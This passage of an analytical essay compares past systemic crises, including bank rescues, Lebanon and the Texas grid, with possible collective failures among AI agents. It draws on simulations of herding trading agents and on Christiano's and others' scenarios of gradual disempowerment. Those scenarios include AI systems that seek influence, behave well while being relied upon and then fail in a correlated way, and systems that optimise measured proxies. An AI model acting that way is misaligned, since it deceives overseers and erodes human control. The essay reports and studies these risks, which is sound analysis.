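Laeven and Valencia believe that early action kept the American bank runs from becoming systemic, and they are probably right, because other banks also had many uninsured deposits. But it is hard to say how close the system came to a wider crisis. The three American banks held only 2% of the country's deposits, and the Federal Reserve's emergency lending peaked at about 1% of banks' liabilities. These figures might be small because the intervention worked or because the danger was limited. Texas in 2021 and the banks in 2008 are clearer near-misses because we know roughly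 how much time they had left before collapse.

### Lebanon without a rescuer

Lebanon's banks had put much of their customers' money into government debt and deposits at the central bank. Many customers had deposited dollars, but the central bank could create only Lebanese pounds. When too few new dollars arrived in 2019, neither the government nor the central bank could repay what it owed. The banks closed for two weeks, then restricted withdrawals, and the government defaulted in March 2020. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund provisionally agreed to lend Lebanon $3 billion if it made reforms, but the country's leaders did not complete them.

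Laeven and Valencia cite an estimate that Lebanon's financial system lost about $70 billion, more than 300% of the country's output in 2022. The percentage is so high partly because the economy had shrunk and the currency had collapsed, and the loss is closer to 135% of output in 2019. This estimate measures lost savings and other assets rather than lost production. Lebanon's output loss over four years was 134%, about twelve times the median for low- and middle-income countries.

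This is what we should expect if damage is limited mainly by rescues, but Lebanon also had other problems. The pandemic began a few months into the crisis, and in August 2020 an explosion destroyed much of Beirut's port. Political deadlock also delayed any plan to divide up the losses. The economy did not stop altogether, because people switched to cash and relatives abroad sent dollars. These limits on the damage came from outside the failed banks, and they would be weaker if the countries where the relatives worked were also in crisis.

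### What rescues usually cost

Most governments step in, often on a large scale. In a typical crisis in Laeven and Valencia's database, emergency lending peaks at 20% of banks' deposits and foreign liabilities. The median direct cost to the government is 6.7% of a year's output in high-income countries and 7.5% elsewhere. Some rescues cost far more, such as Indonesia's after 1997, which cost more than half of a year's output.

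These costs include what governments spent on recapitalising banks and honouring guarantees. They leave out the risk on guarantees that nobody used, and they don't subtract money that governments later recovered. They also leave out Lebanon, which has no available figure for direct costs. The medians therefore describe spending by governments that could pay, and are a poor guide to the cost of a rescue in a country that can't afford one.

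In rich countries, the median cost of a rescue is about a fifth of the median output loss. Rescues would be worth the money if they prevented even a modest further loss, but the data can't show how much they prevented. Rich and poor countries mostly use the same tools, but rich countries guarantee banks' debts more often, perhaps because people trust their governments to pay.

### Whether rescues make the next crisis worse

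The main objection to rescues is that they encourage people to take more risk, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a bank has 5 from its shareholders and 95 from lenders, and it can make a bet with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing everything. The bet loses 1 on average, but the shareholders can lose only their 5, so they gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 on average. Lenders would normally refuse to fund such a bet or charge a lot for it. If they expect the government to repay them, they have little reason to do either.

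CBPP recommends that shareholders bear their losses and that creditors pay a heavy penalty if the government can't avoid a bailout. But penalizing creditors can undermine a rescue, which calms a panic by convincing lenders that they will get their money back. Lehman's creditors took large losses, and lenders then pulled their money out of other firms. In 2023 the government let Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lose their money but protected all its depositors. That may discourage shareholders from backing reckless banks, but large depositors also learned that they may not need to check whether a bank is safe.

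Regulation can offset some of this. Since 2008, regulators have required banks to hold more capital and more assets that they can quickly sell. The pandemic did not set off the wave of banking crises that many people feared, and Laeven and Valencia credit both stronger banks and enormous government support. Their effects are hard to separate, so the pandemic is only weak evidence that banks could now survive a similar shock without help.

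An upper bound on harm has to cover the case where a rescue fails after everyone has relied on rescues for decades. If past rescues let banks grow larger and borrow more than they otherwise would have, the harm that a failed rescue would cause has been growing even while recorded losses stayed limited.

### What a backstop needs

A backstop needs enough time and the authority to act, a solvent rescuer outside the failing system, and a correct diagnosis. The cases differ in which of these they had.

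| | Time | Solvent outside rescuer | Authority | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | minutes | almost none | yes | mostly, but the cuts also hit gas supplies |
| United States, 2008 | hours to weeks | the government and central bank | incomplete until Congress acted | only after changes of plan |
| United States, March 2023 | a weekend | the government and central bank | yes, under an emergency exception | probably |
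| Lebanon, from 2019 | months | none that acted in time | blocked by political deadlock | available, but leaders did not act on it |

The time available to intervene can be a matter of luck. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, which gave officials two days to prepare before the markets reopened. In Texas, the grid frequency took almost 20 minutes to fall from near normal to 59.4 Hz. In 2025, the Spanish grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, too fast for operators to do much.

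The rescuer has to be able to absorb the losses. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed bank debts worth more than twice its annual output, and two years later the government needed a rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Ireland got help because its neighbours were in better shape, as SPP's were during the Texas storm, but a failure that hits every country at once leaves fewer rescuers.

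Governments can lack the authority to intervene when a crisis hits. The House of Representatives rejected TARP on 29 September 2008, and share prices plunged before Congress passed it four days later. Congress has since restricted some of the tools that worked. The Treasury can no longer guarantee money market funds as it did in 2008, and the Federal Reserve is barred from designing an emergency loan for a single failing firm. Congress briefly lifted the ban on guaranteeing funds during the pandemic and might do so again, but its members would have to agree in time.

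Diagnosis is difficult because a bank that is short of cash looks much like one that is insolvent. Ireland's government thought its banks were only short of cash, but they were insolvent. Laeven and Valencia suggest that poorer countries may lend to failing banks for too long because they can't tell the two conditions apart, or because they have no money to recapitalise the banks. A wrong diagnosis can also make an intervention harmful. In Spain, for example, automatic load shedding may have raised the voltage.

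If each of the four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two-thirds of the time. In practice they probably fail together, because a larger and faster crisis leaves less time to respond, weakens more of the possible rescuers and is harder to understand. Past limits may hold again in most banking crises, but an upper bound also has to cover the crises in which the backstop fails.

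Financial rescues also have an advantage that does not carry over to other systems. A central bank can create enough of its own currency to meet any shortage of it, though at some risk of inflation. In 2021, grid operators in Texas could not create more electricity, so they could only decide who would go without, and carmakers short of microchips had to wait for factories to catch up.

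## What is known about collective failures among AI agents

Most of the evidence about collective failures among AI agents comes from mathematical models and simulations. No such failure seems to have done large-scale harm by early December 2026, but widespread use of agents is very recent. The American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

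### Ways for a group of agents to fail

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report, whose lead author is Lewis Hammond, distinguishes three types of failure according to the agents' goals and lists seven risk factors that can lead to them. It illustrates these with 13 case studies, of which three are historical, three are the report's own experiments and seven come from earlier research.

| Failure type or risk factor | What it means | Evidence in the case studies |
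|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways | Experiment |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals leave everyone worse off than necessary | Soviet automated nuclear retaliation; experiments |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they should compete | German petrol prices; experiment |
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Experiments |
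| Network effects | Small changes or errors spread through connections | 2010 Flash Crash; experiments |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards harmful behaviour | German petrol prices; experiments |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to one another's reactions | 2010 Flash Crash; simulated military crises |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't back out of threats | Soviet automated nuclear retaliation; experiments |
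| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that its members lack | German petrol prices; experiment |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents give attackers new openings | Experiments |

The historical evidence is limited. The Soviet system never launched anything, so we can learn from it that people will build such a system, but not how it would fail. The other two cases are observed failures, but they involved pricing software and trading algorithms much simpler than today's agents.

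In the driving experiment, two language models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Hammond and colleagues had trained one to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed a sensible rule, but the experimenters chose rules that clash, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents would fail this way in practice.

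Other risks in the report are still hypothetical. For example, AI assistants might drain a bank of deposits by constantly moving their users' money to whichever bank pays the most interest. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was very quick even though people had to decide for themselves to withdraw, and agents could probably move money faster.

### From one fault to many

Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, start with a single agent. They estimate its expected harm by multiplying the probability, severity and reach of a harmful action.

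If an agent has a chance h of doing something harmful at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With a 0.4% chance per step and 12 steps, that is 4.7%. Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that nobody can undo. Reach is how many accounts, records or systems the action can affect.

The chance of harm, the irreversible share of the damage and its reach can all rise together. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, an attack raises the chance of harm to 18% per step, which makes at least one harmful action 91% likely. It also cuts the reversible share of the damage from 85% to 25% and multiplies reach by 2.5. By the formula, expected harm is then about 240 times as high as before. Estimating the three factors separately and multiplying their averages would miss this link. In a simulation of the example, the true expected loss was 2.1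 times that product.

A shared model creates a similar link between agents. Suppose each agent loses an average of 1 a year from its own mistakes, and there is a 0.5% chance each year that a flaw in the model makes every agent lose another 100. The expected loss is 1.5 per agent per year. In a very large group, the losses from separate mistakes average out to about 1 per agent, but the shared flaw affects every agent at once. The flaw occurs in half of the worst 1% of years, so the average loss per agent in those years is 0.5 × 100 + 1 = 51, however many agents there are.

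Nagaraj and Lee also simulated how much money would have to be set aside per agent to cover a one-in-a-hundred loss. The amount was $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent in a group of 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent in a group of 256 that shared a model.

Faults can also spread from agent to agent. If each agent has links to four others and a 20% chance of passing a fault along each link, it infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. Above an average of 1, which Nagaraj and Lee call β, a fault can reach a large share S of all agents, where

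S = 1 − e^(−βS)

Faults can spread by a second route when agents exchange messages, because a compromised agent can persuade another to do something harmful. If this adds 0.4 infections per agent, β rises to 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. Someone who checked only the technical links would judge the group safe. This calculation assumes that a persuaded agent can pass on the fault by both routes, which may not always be true.

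Lastly, agents may copy one another. If each agent adds a fraction λ of the others' average harm to its own, the group's harm is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would otherwise be. A constant λ amplifies an existing shock but does not create one. But if stress raises λ from 0.2 to 0.8, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5, and the group's harm quadruples even if every agent runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture, because nobody has tested whether agents copy one another more under stress. All their numbers are illustrative, so their work explains how joint failures could happen but not how likely or large they would be.

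### How alike different models are

Using several models should help against dependence on a common model, but only if the models make different mistakes. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were across models.

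More capable models behaved more alike, and models from the same company were not clearly more alike than models from different companies. Averaging over any number of models removed only about half the variation in a single model's behaviour. Seven models is a small sample, and the 21 pairs are not independent because each model appears in six. But Wang and Saxena cite a similar finding from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

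Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more language models there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, so the models' similar behaviour was useful while the information they shared was right.

In a second version, every agent received commentary in every round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, with instructions to trade on the lower value. With only language models in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The experiment shows how much damage a shared error can do, but it doesn't measure how often agents would share one, because all of them were given the same commentary.

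### Wealth managers that sell together

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models AI agents that manage the savings of many clients. The agents follow fixed rules and trade 20 large American stocks, whose underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real data from 1990 to 2022. In the baseline, the agents manage 5% of the market.

Each agent forms a view of the stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. Half of the agents sell when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve a client's stock holdings when the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price movements, so many agents trade on the same days.

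Kohli took the AI companies' market shares from chatbot use in September 2026, when the largest had 80.5%, and used Ross and colleagues' figure for the similarity between models. On these figures, the agents' views are as varied as those of about two independent investors, no matter how many clients the agents serve. Spreading clients evenly over a very large number of companies would raise that number only to 3.5.

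In the model, shared opinions mostly cause crowding in particular stocks rather than the market-wide selling that could lead to a crash, because an agent that likes one stock usually sells another to buy it. Replacing the actual market shares with equal shares for ten companies made almost no difference to market-wide selling. The automatic risk rules mattered much more, because they make many agents cut their holdings at once.

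Kohli's main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days, taking the fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. That fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser with the same views that reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

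Spreading the agents' trades over five days reduced the measure by 24%, giving agents different risk settings reduced it by 52%, and limiting their total trading on days of heavy selling reduced it by 35%. All three together reduced it by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients.

Kohli also replayed past market falls with agents managing 10% of the market.

| Episode | Largest fall without agents | Change with agents | Change with agents and all three safeguards |
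|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | +2.5 points | +0.7 points |
| 2000–01 | 26.3% | +1.1 points | −0.4 points |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −1.5 points | −1.1 points |
| 2011 | 18.8% | +1.8 points | +0.3 points |
| 2018 | 23.2% | +0.9 points | +0.1 points |
| 2020 | 39.7% | +8.6 points | +2.5 points |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |

Agents made the sudden crash of 2020 much deeper. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and began buying again before the lowest point, which made the final fall slightly smaller. However, their trading pushed prices down by as much as 6% during the decline.

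None of these runs spirals out of control, largely because Kohli's main model assumes that doubling the sales raises their effect on prices by only about 41%, so each round of selling moves prices less as sales mount. If the effect did not weaken, and every 1% fall made agents sell enough to cause a further 0.5% fall, the total would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2%. If each fall caused another 0.95 times its size, the total would be 20%, and at 1 times its size the fall would never stop. When Kohli made the effect proportional to sales and gave every agent automatic risk rules, the main measure reached 10.5% with agents managing 20% of the market.

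Kohli concludes that regulators should worry more about synchronised rules than about the number of models. That is reasonable for market-wide selling, but a variety of models still helps when one of them fails. In the simulations, false information lowered the market by 1.05% when it reached only the largest company's agents, and by 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal companies. Variety made no difference when the information reached every company's agents.

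The model leaves out bonds, lending and professional traders who might buy when agents sell. Agents' share of the market is an assumption, since nobody has good data on it.

### Experiments with groups of language models

Language models don't always follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), as summarised by Nagaraj and Lee, used them to repeat an experiment in which traders each receive a private hint about an asset and can see what earlier traders did. The models followed their own hint 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. They ignored it to follow the crowd in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people.

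This changed when Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit. The models then began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, though they still missed most of those opportunities. They also made plain errors in about a quarter of their decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad, even though the instructions stated the probabilities in full. If different models learned the same colour convention from human writing, they might all make this mistake at once.

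Agents had stronger incentives to follow others in Fu and colleagues' simulated bank, and they usually caused it to fail. Larger simulations have also produced bubbles. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes a market of up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and pushed prices up, and the rising prices seemed to confirm the optimism.

Wang and Saxena measured how three 2026 language models traded, then filled a simulated market with agents that traded the same way as the models. A simulated crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when the market contained 400 agents whose model sold as prices fell, even though nobody was attacking or misleading them. An automatic freeze on orders or a strict limit on losses prevented the extra damage if it took effect without waiting for the language model.

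Outside finance, Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested whether 15 language models could share a fishing lake, a pasture and the right to pollute without overusing them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, even the best model sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result may be out of date, but better reasoning doesn't remove the incentive to take more than a fair share.

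These experiments make collective failures plausible, but they don't measure the risk outside the laboratory. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. Another survey, *Agentic Trading* (2026), calls flash crashes from crowded trades "mechanistically plausible", which seems about right.

### Warnings from financial authorities

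Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents could amplify volatility in stressed markets if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also said that authorities should consider simultaneous disruption at many firms more likely.

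Breeden was describing a future risk. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding.

Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

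In February 2025, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve had similarly warned that trading agents told to maximise profits might converge on the same strategies and fuel bubbles and crashes. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI. Officials take the risk seriously, but their warnings rest largely on the same kinds of models and simulations, so they add little independent evidence.

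### Incidents so far

The closest historical cases involve simpler automation. By October 1987, investors had put $60–90 billion of shares under formulas that triggered sales as prices fell, according to Kohli. Those sales contributed to a crash in which American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading algorithms reacted to a large automated sale and to one another, and nearly $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. A five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon.

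Systems that depend on the same software can also fail together without interacting. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers running its software, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Agents might fail together in the same way if they shared a faulty model.

In November 2026 several outages in quick succession locked Americans out of bank accounts, stopped them from boarding flights and cut off their email. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reported that the outages probably weren't connected, and Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, also pointed to ordinary technical causes, though the outages could easily be mistaken for a collective failure among agents.

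Misbehaviour by individual agents is much more common. In September 2026 the news site Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most with no known harm outside the companies' own systems (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Incidents, however many, are a collective failure only if they happen together or cause one another. But if many of them come from the same flaw in the same model, that flaw might affect many agents at once.

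The lack of a large collective failure so far is weak evidence of safety. If such failures happened once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in the first two years would still be 67%. The evidence is even weaker because agents had little control over money or infrastructure for much of that time.

Small collective failures may also have gone unnoticed. In Kohli's simulations, agents managing 15% of the market raised its yearly volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%, but made sudden falls noticeably worse. A regulator watching only yearly volatility would probably have missed the danger until a crash.

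## Whether the limits on past crises would hold for AI agents

No collective failure among AI agents has yet done large-scale harm, so the fifth premise of the bounding argument, that such failures are relevantly like past systemic crises, can only be supported by comparing the two. An upper bound depends most on whether the damage would end in the same way. Past crises ended because something stopped the losses and people then restored the system. Both steps might be easier or much harder with AI agents than with banks.

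### Why the harm might be smaller than in 2008

Software is usually easier to stop and restore than a failed bank or a flooded factory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect companies to control advanced AI with methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. Even if the agent is unreliable, the company can give it access to only one account, install a circuit breaker that halts payments above a daily limit, and hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it.

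People could also take over some of the work, and a failure confined to software would leave factories, power lines and workers' knowledge intact. That should help, but it doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. The 2008 crisis also left factories intact, yet American unemployment took about nine years to return to normal because the crisis had damaged banks, household finances and jobs. The economy would recover quickly from a failure among AI agents only if people fixed the failure before many companies went bankrupt or stopped lending to one another.

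Agents also do only part of the economy's work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because organisations have to change how they work before they can rely on a new technology, and this has often taken decades. Electric power did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the factories around it. Safety gives hospitals a further reason to be slow. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

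The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. Slow adoption would give people time to prepare, but it wouldn't limit the severity of failures once agents were widely used.

A failure in a small part of the economy can cause losses larger than that part's share of output. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, most of the lost growth came from outside the disaster area. If AI agents handle payments or freight, their failure could stop much of the economy even if they account for little of its output.

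Narayanan and Kapoor also think that societies adapt, partly because badly controlled AI loses money. Cautious Waymo leads the self-driving car market, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. They acknowledge that social media went differently, because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. The harms from collective failures among agents would probably be similarly hard to trace. If agents from forty companies together cause a market crash, no single product is clearly to blame and each company bears only part of the losses. The incentives that make individual agents safer may therefore do little to make their interactions safer.

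Their argument leaves out military AI, and they accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They describe their picture as the median outcome, so about half of the possibilities are worse and it can't serve as an upper bound. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that the main defence against misuse of AI should be resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. But they call governments' efforts so far underwhelming, consider systems such as schools, hospitals and power grids poorly defended, and don't expect the transition to be smooth by default. If the limit on harm depends on investment that governments have not made, we can't yet count on that limit.

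### Why it might be larger

In most past crises, someone nearby was unharmed and could help. France sent power to Spain in 2025, and Seagate kept making hard drives when Western Digital's factory flooded. This help could disappear if many AI agents depend on the same model and fail together. Suppose ten equal companies supply a country's medicines, and each can raise its output by 20%. If one company stops, the other nine can replace its output by producing 11% more. If five stop because their agents run on the same faulty model, the other five can supply only 60% of what the country needs. They might supply even less if the same fault has also stopped lorries and payments.

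The people trying to contain a crisis might rely on the same agents that are failing. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, only automated defences will be able to detect and suppress the dangerous ones. If those defences also use machine learning, they can develop the same fault. Christiano is concerned with systems that come to seek influence, but ordinary mistakes raise a similar problem. If a central bank's agents run on the same model as the traders' agents, both might misread the same figures. Texas had a similar dependence in 2021, when gas suppliers needed electricity from the power stations they supplied.

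People may also lose the ability to take over. An office where 20 people supervise agents that do the work of 200 people can't do most of that work without them, however skilled the 20 are. Skills may decline as well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect people and companies to invest less in human skills that they think AI will soon replace, possibly before AI can do so.

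Some early evidence from medicine suggests that skills could decline quite quickly after AI is introduced, but not that people would be helpless without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed at the same time, and the doctors still found most of what they had found before.

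Each of the four conditions for a backstop could go either way.

| Condition | What would help | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Circuit breakers act without waiting for a person | Agents may do irreversible damage before reaching a limit |
| Outside rescuer | Companies can switch to another model or to people | Other models may make the same mistakes, and people may be too few or out of practice |
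| Authority | A company can shut down its own agents | Perhaps nobody has the power to stop every company's agents |
| Correct diagnosis | Logs can show what each agent did | The tools that read the logs may share the fault |

Time to intervene looks like the easiest condition to meet, because a circuit breaker can act as fast as the agents. But switching off agents that run a hospital's pharmacy or balance a power grid might do more damage than the fault. An outside rescuer may be the hardest to find, because nobody can quickly train thousands of pharmacists or build and test a replacement for a faulty model.

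### How long the agents would have to be down

Suppose a failure stops half of a country's output for 10 days. The loss, as a share of a year's output, is

0.5 × 10/365 = 1.4%

This is about a thirtieth of the Dallas Fed's low estimate of what the 2008 crisis cost the United States, which was 40% of a year's output. To lose that much, the country would have to go without half of its production for 292 days (0.4 × 365/0.5).

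| What happens | Loss, as a share of a year's output |
|---|---|
| Output halves at once and recovers fully after 10 days | 1.4% |
| The same, but output takes two days to fall by half | 1.2% |
| Output halves at once and recovers fully after 20 days | 2.7% |
| Output halves for 10 days, then stays 5% down for two years | 11.4% |
| Output halves at once and recovers fully after 292 days | 40% |

A sudden collapse causes only slightly more loss than one that takes two days, but doubling the time to restore output doubles the loss. The last part of the recovery can matter even more. In the fourth row, nine-tenths of the stopped work resumes after 10 days, and the remaining tenth causes most of the loss. If that tenth never resumed, the total loss would pass 40% in less than eight years. The speed of collapse still matters indirectly, because a faster collapse leaves rescuers less time to contain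 a fault, and a larger failure may take longer to repair.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 shows how long restoration can take. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and it took about six days to get 97% of the affected computers running again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the backlog.

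Agents could be harder to restore because they act on the world. If they made a million payments in a day and some were wrong, restoring the previous day's records would erase the correct payments too, so people would have to sort the wrong payments from the correct ones. Meanwhile, the recipients may have spent the money. If the fault is in the model itself, restarting the agents would not fix it.

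Even so, it is hard to see how a fault in software alone could keep half of a rich country's production down for 292 days. This is the best argument for expecting less harm than in 2008. It is weaker if the failure wrecks equipment, sets off a banking crisis or affects the people who would have to do the repairs.

The calculation overstates the loss if factories can make up for lost production later. It leaves out deaths, destroyed savings and political consequences, which could be far more important. It also values everything at its price, so a day without tap water counts for very little, even though losing half of a country's water, food deliveries and hospital care for ten days could kill many people.

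### Failures that never reach a recovery

A calculation like this assumes that people notice the failure and want to restore what they had. Christiano describes a failure in which people might do neither. Goals that people can measure are easier to pursue than the goals they really care about. For example, police can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. AI systems can try an enormous number of strategies, so Christiano expects them to get much better at improving the measured figure than at achieving what it is meant to represent. Profits, crime figures and surveys could all look good while people gradually lost control of the economy and government.

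People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because they would be getting richer for a while. Some countries might slow down, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. The usual measures of a crisis would not capture this, because if output keeps rising, the output loss is zero and there is no slump to recover from.

Christiano also thinks that this slow loss of control could end suddenly. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, which would behave well for as long as that led people to rely on them more. Eventually society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". The failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when recovery was hardest. A local shock would put some systems in conditions that their training had not covered, and their errors would create worse conditions for other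 systems, spreading the failure further. If people had dealt well with every small failure, they might never have had a medium-sized one to warn them.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is more concerned with accumulated damage. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she imagines 2040 as a time when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and faked media and constant surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

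An example shows how repeated recoveries could end this way. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of reserves, such as savings, spare equipment and public trust. Every shock uses up 30, and the society regains 20 before the next one. It enters the second shock with 90 and the third with 80. The eighth shock is no larger than the first, but it uses up the 30 units the society has left.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could harm people without an attack or final shock. They argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, wages shrink as a share of the economy and consumers have less say in what companies produce. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters. These changes reinforce each other because those with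 economic power can influence politicians, who can then make rules that favour more automation. At first people might lose only their relative influence while still becoming richer. Later they might be unable to meet their basic needs or do anything about it.

Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. They tend to be less democratic than others, although researchers disagree about how much of this is due to oil. No country has gone without human workers altogether, so we can't tell from this comparison how far the process would go.

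If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the limits on past crises are less reliable than they seem. Governments rescued banks and paid unemployment benefits partly because they needed working economies and voters' support. A government that no longer needed most of its people might still have the money and authority to rescue them, but less reason to do so.

### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, organise and resist. Kasirzadeh mentions resistance to surveillance, but in her account it leads governments to watch people more closely. Public opposition has changed the course of some technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the backlash against nuclear power severely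 limited its use in many countries.

But resistance can also do harm. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people's expectations about AI could cause before the technology itself does, much as expectations can cause a bank run. Fear of losing control to AI might lead to sensible laws or to violent conflict. Resistance therefore makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't limit the harm.

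The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted that a world only half under human control would last. He argued that if AI systems mostly did what people wanted, people would use them to build better ones and undo the damage. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano accepted that the slow phase could be brief, perhaps a couple of years, and said at the time that his median expectation was for people to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's argument is a good reason to doubt a long decline, but one of the two outcomes he expects instead, the loss of nearly all human control, is worse than any crisis on record.

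Narayanan and Kapoor think that accumulating harms are unlikely to be existential, though they take them very seriously. They note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers. Her reply to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity is also weak. She argues that the modern world is much more connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that became global. But world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021. Greater connection explains how a crisis spreads, but not why nobody could recover from it.

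The objection about attackers doesn't apply to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and most of the safeguards in *AI as Normal Technology* don't address it. A circuit breaker stops an agent that exceeds a limit, but disempowerment can happen while every agent stays within its limits and does what its owner wants. The better reply is that voters still have political power and could use it to tax automated companies or keep certain decisions in human hands. That could well work if they act early enough, but restricting AI systems is harder once voters depend on them. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, compares giving up AI at that stage to running a modern economy without computers.

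### Whether a slow drift counts as a crisis

Gradual disempowerment fits the definition of an emergent collective failure if we count a loss of human control as a breakdown. It would result from seemingly sensible choices by many companies, governments and consumers, none of whom could cause it alone. Grey and Segerie treat both sudden and accumulating harms as systemic risks. Gradual disempowerment is less clearly a systemic crisis, because the economy would keep producing goods, though less and less for the benefit of most people. In Spain's 2025 blackout, by contrast, the grid stopped delivering power.

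The 2008 crisis is a fair comparison for the causes of such a drift, but it is little help in estimating the size of the harm. In 2008 everyone could see that banks were failing, and governments wanted to restore lending. Past crises are poor evidence about a process with no obvious start and perhaps nobody both willing and able to reverse it.

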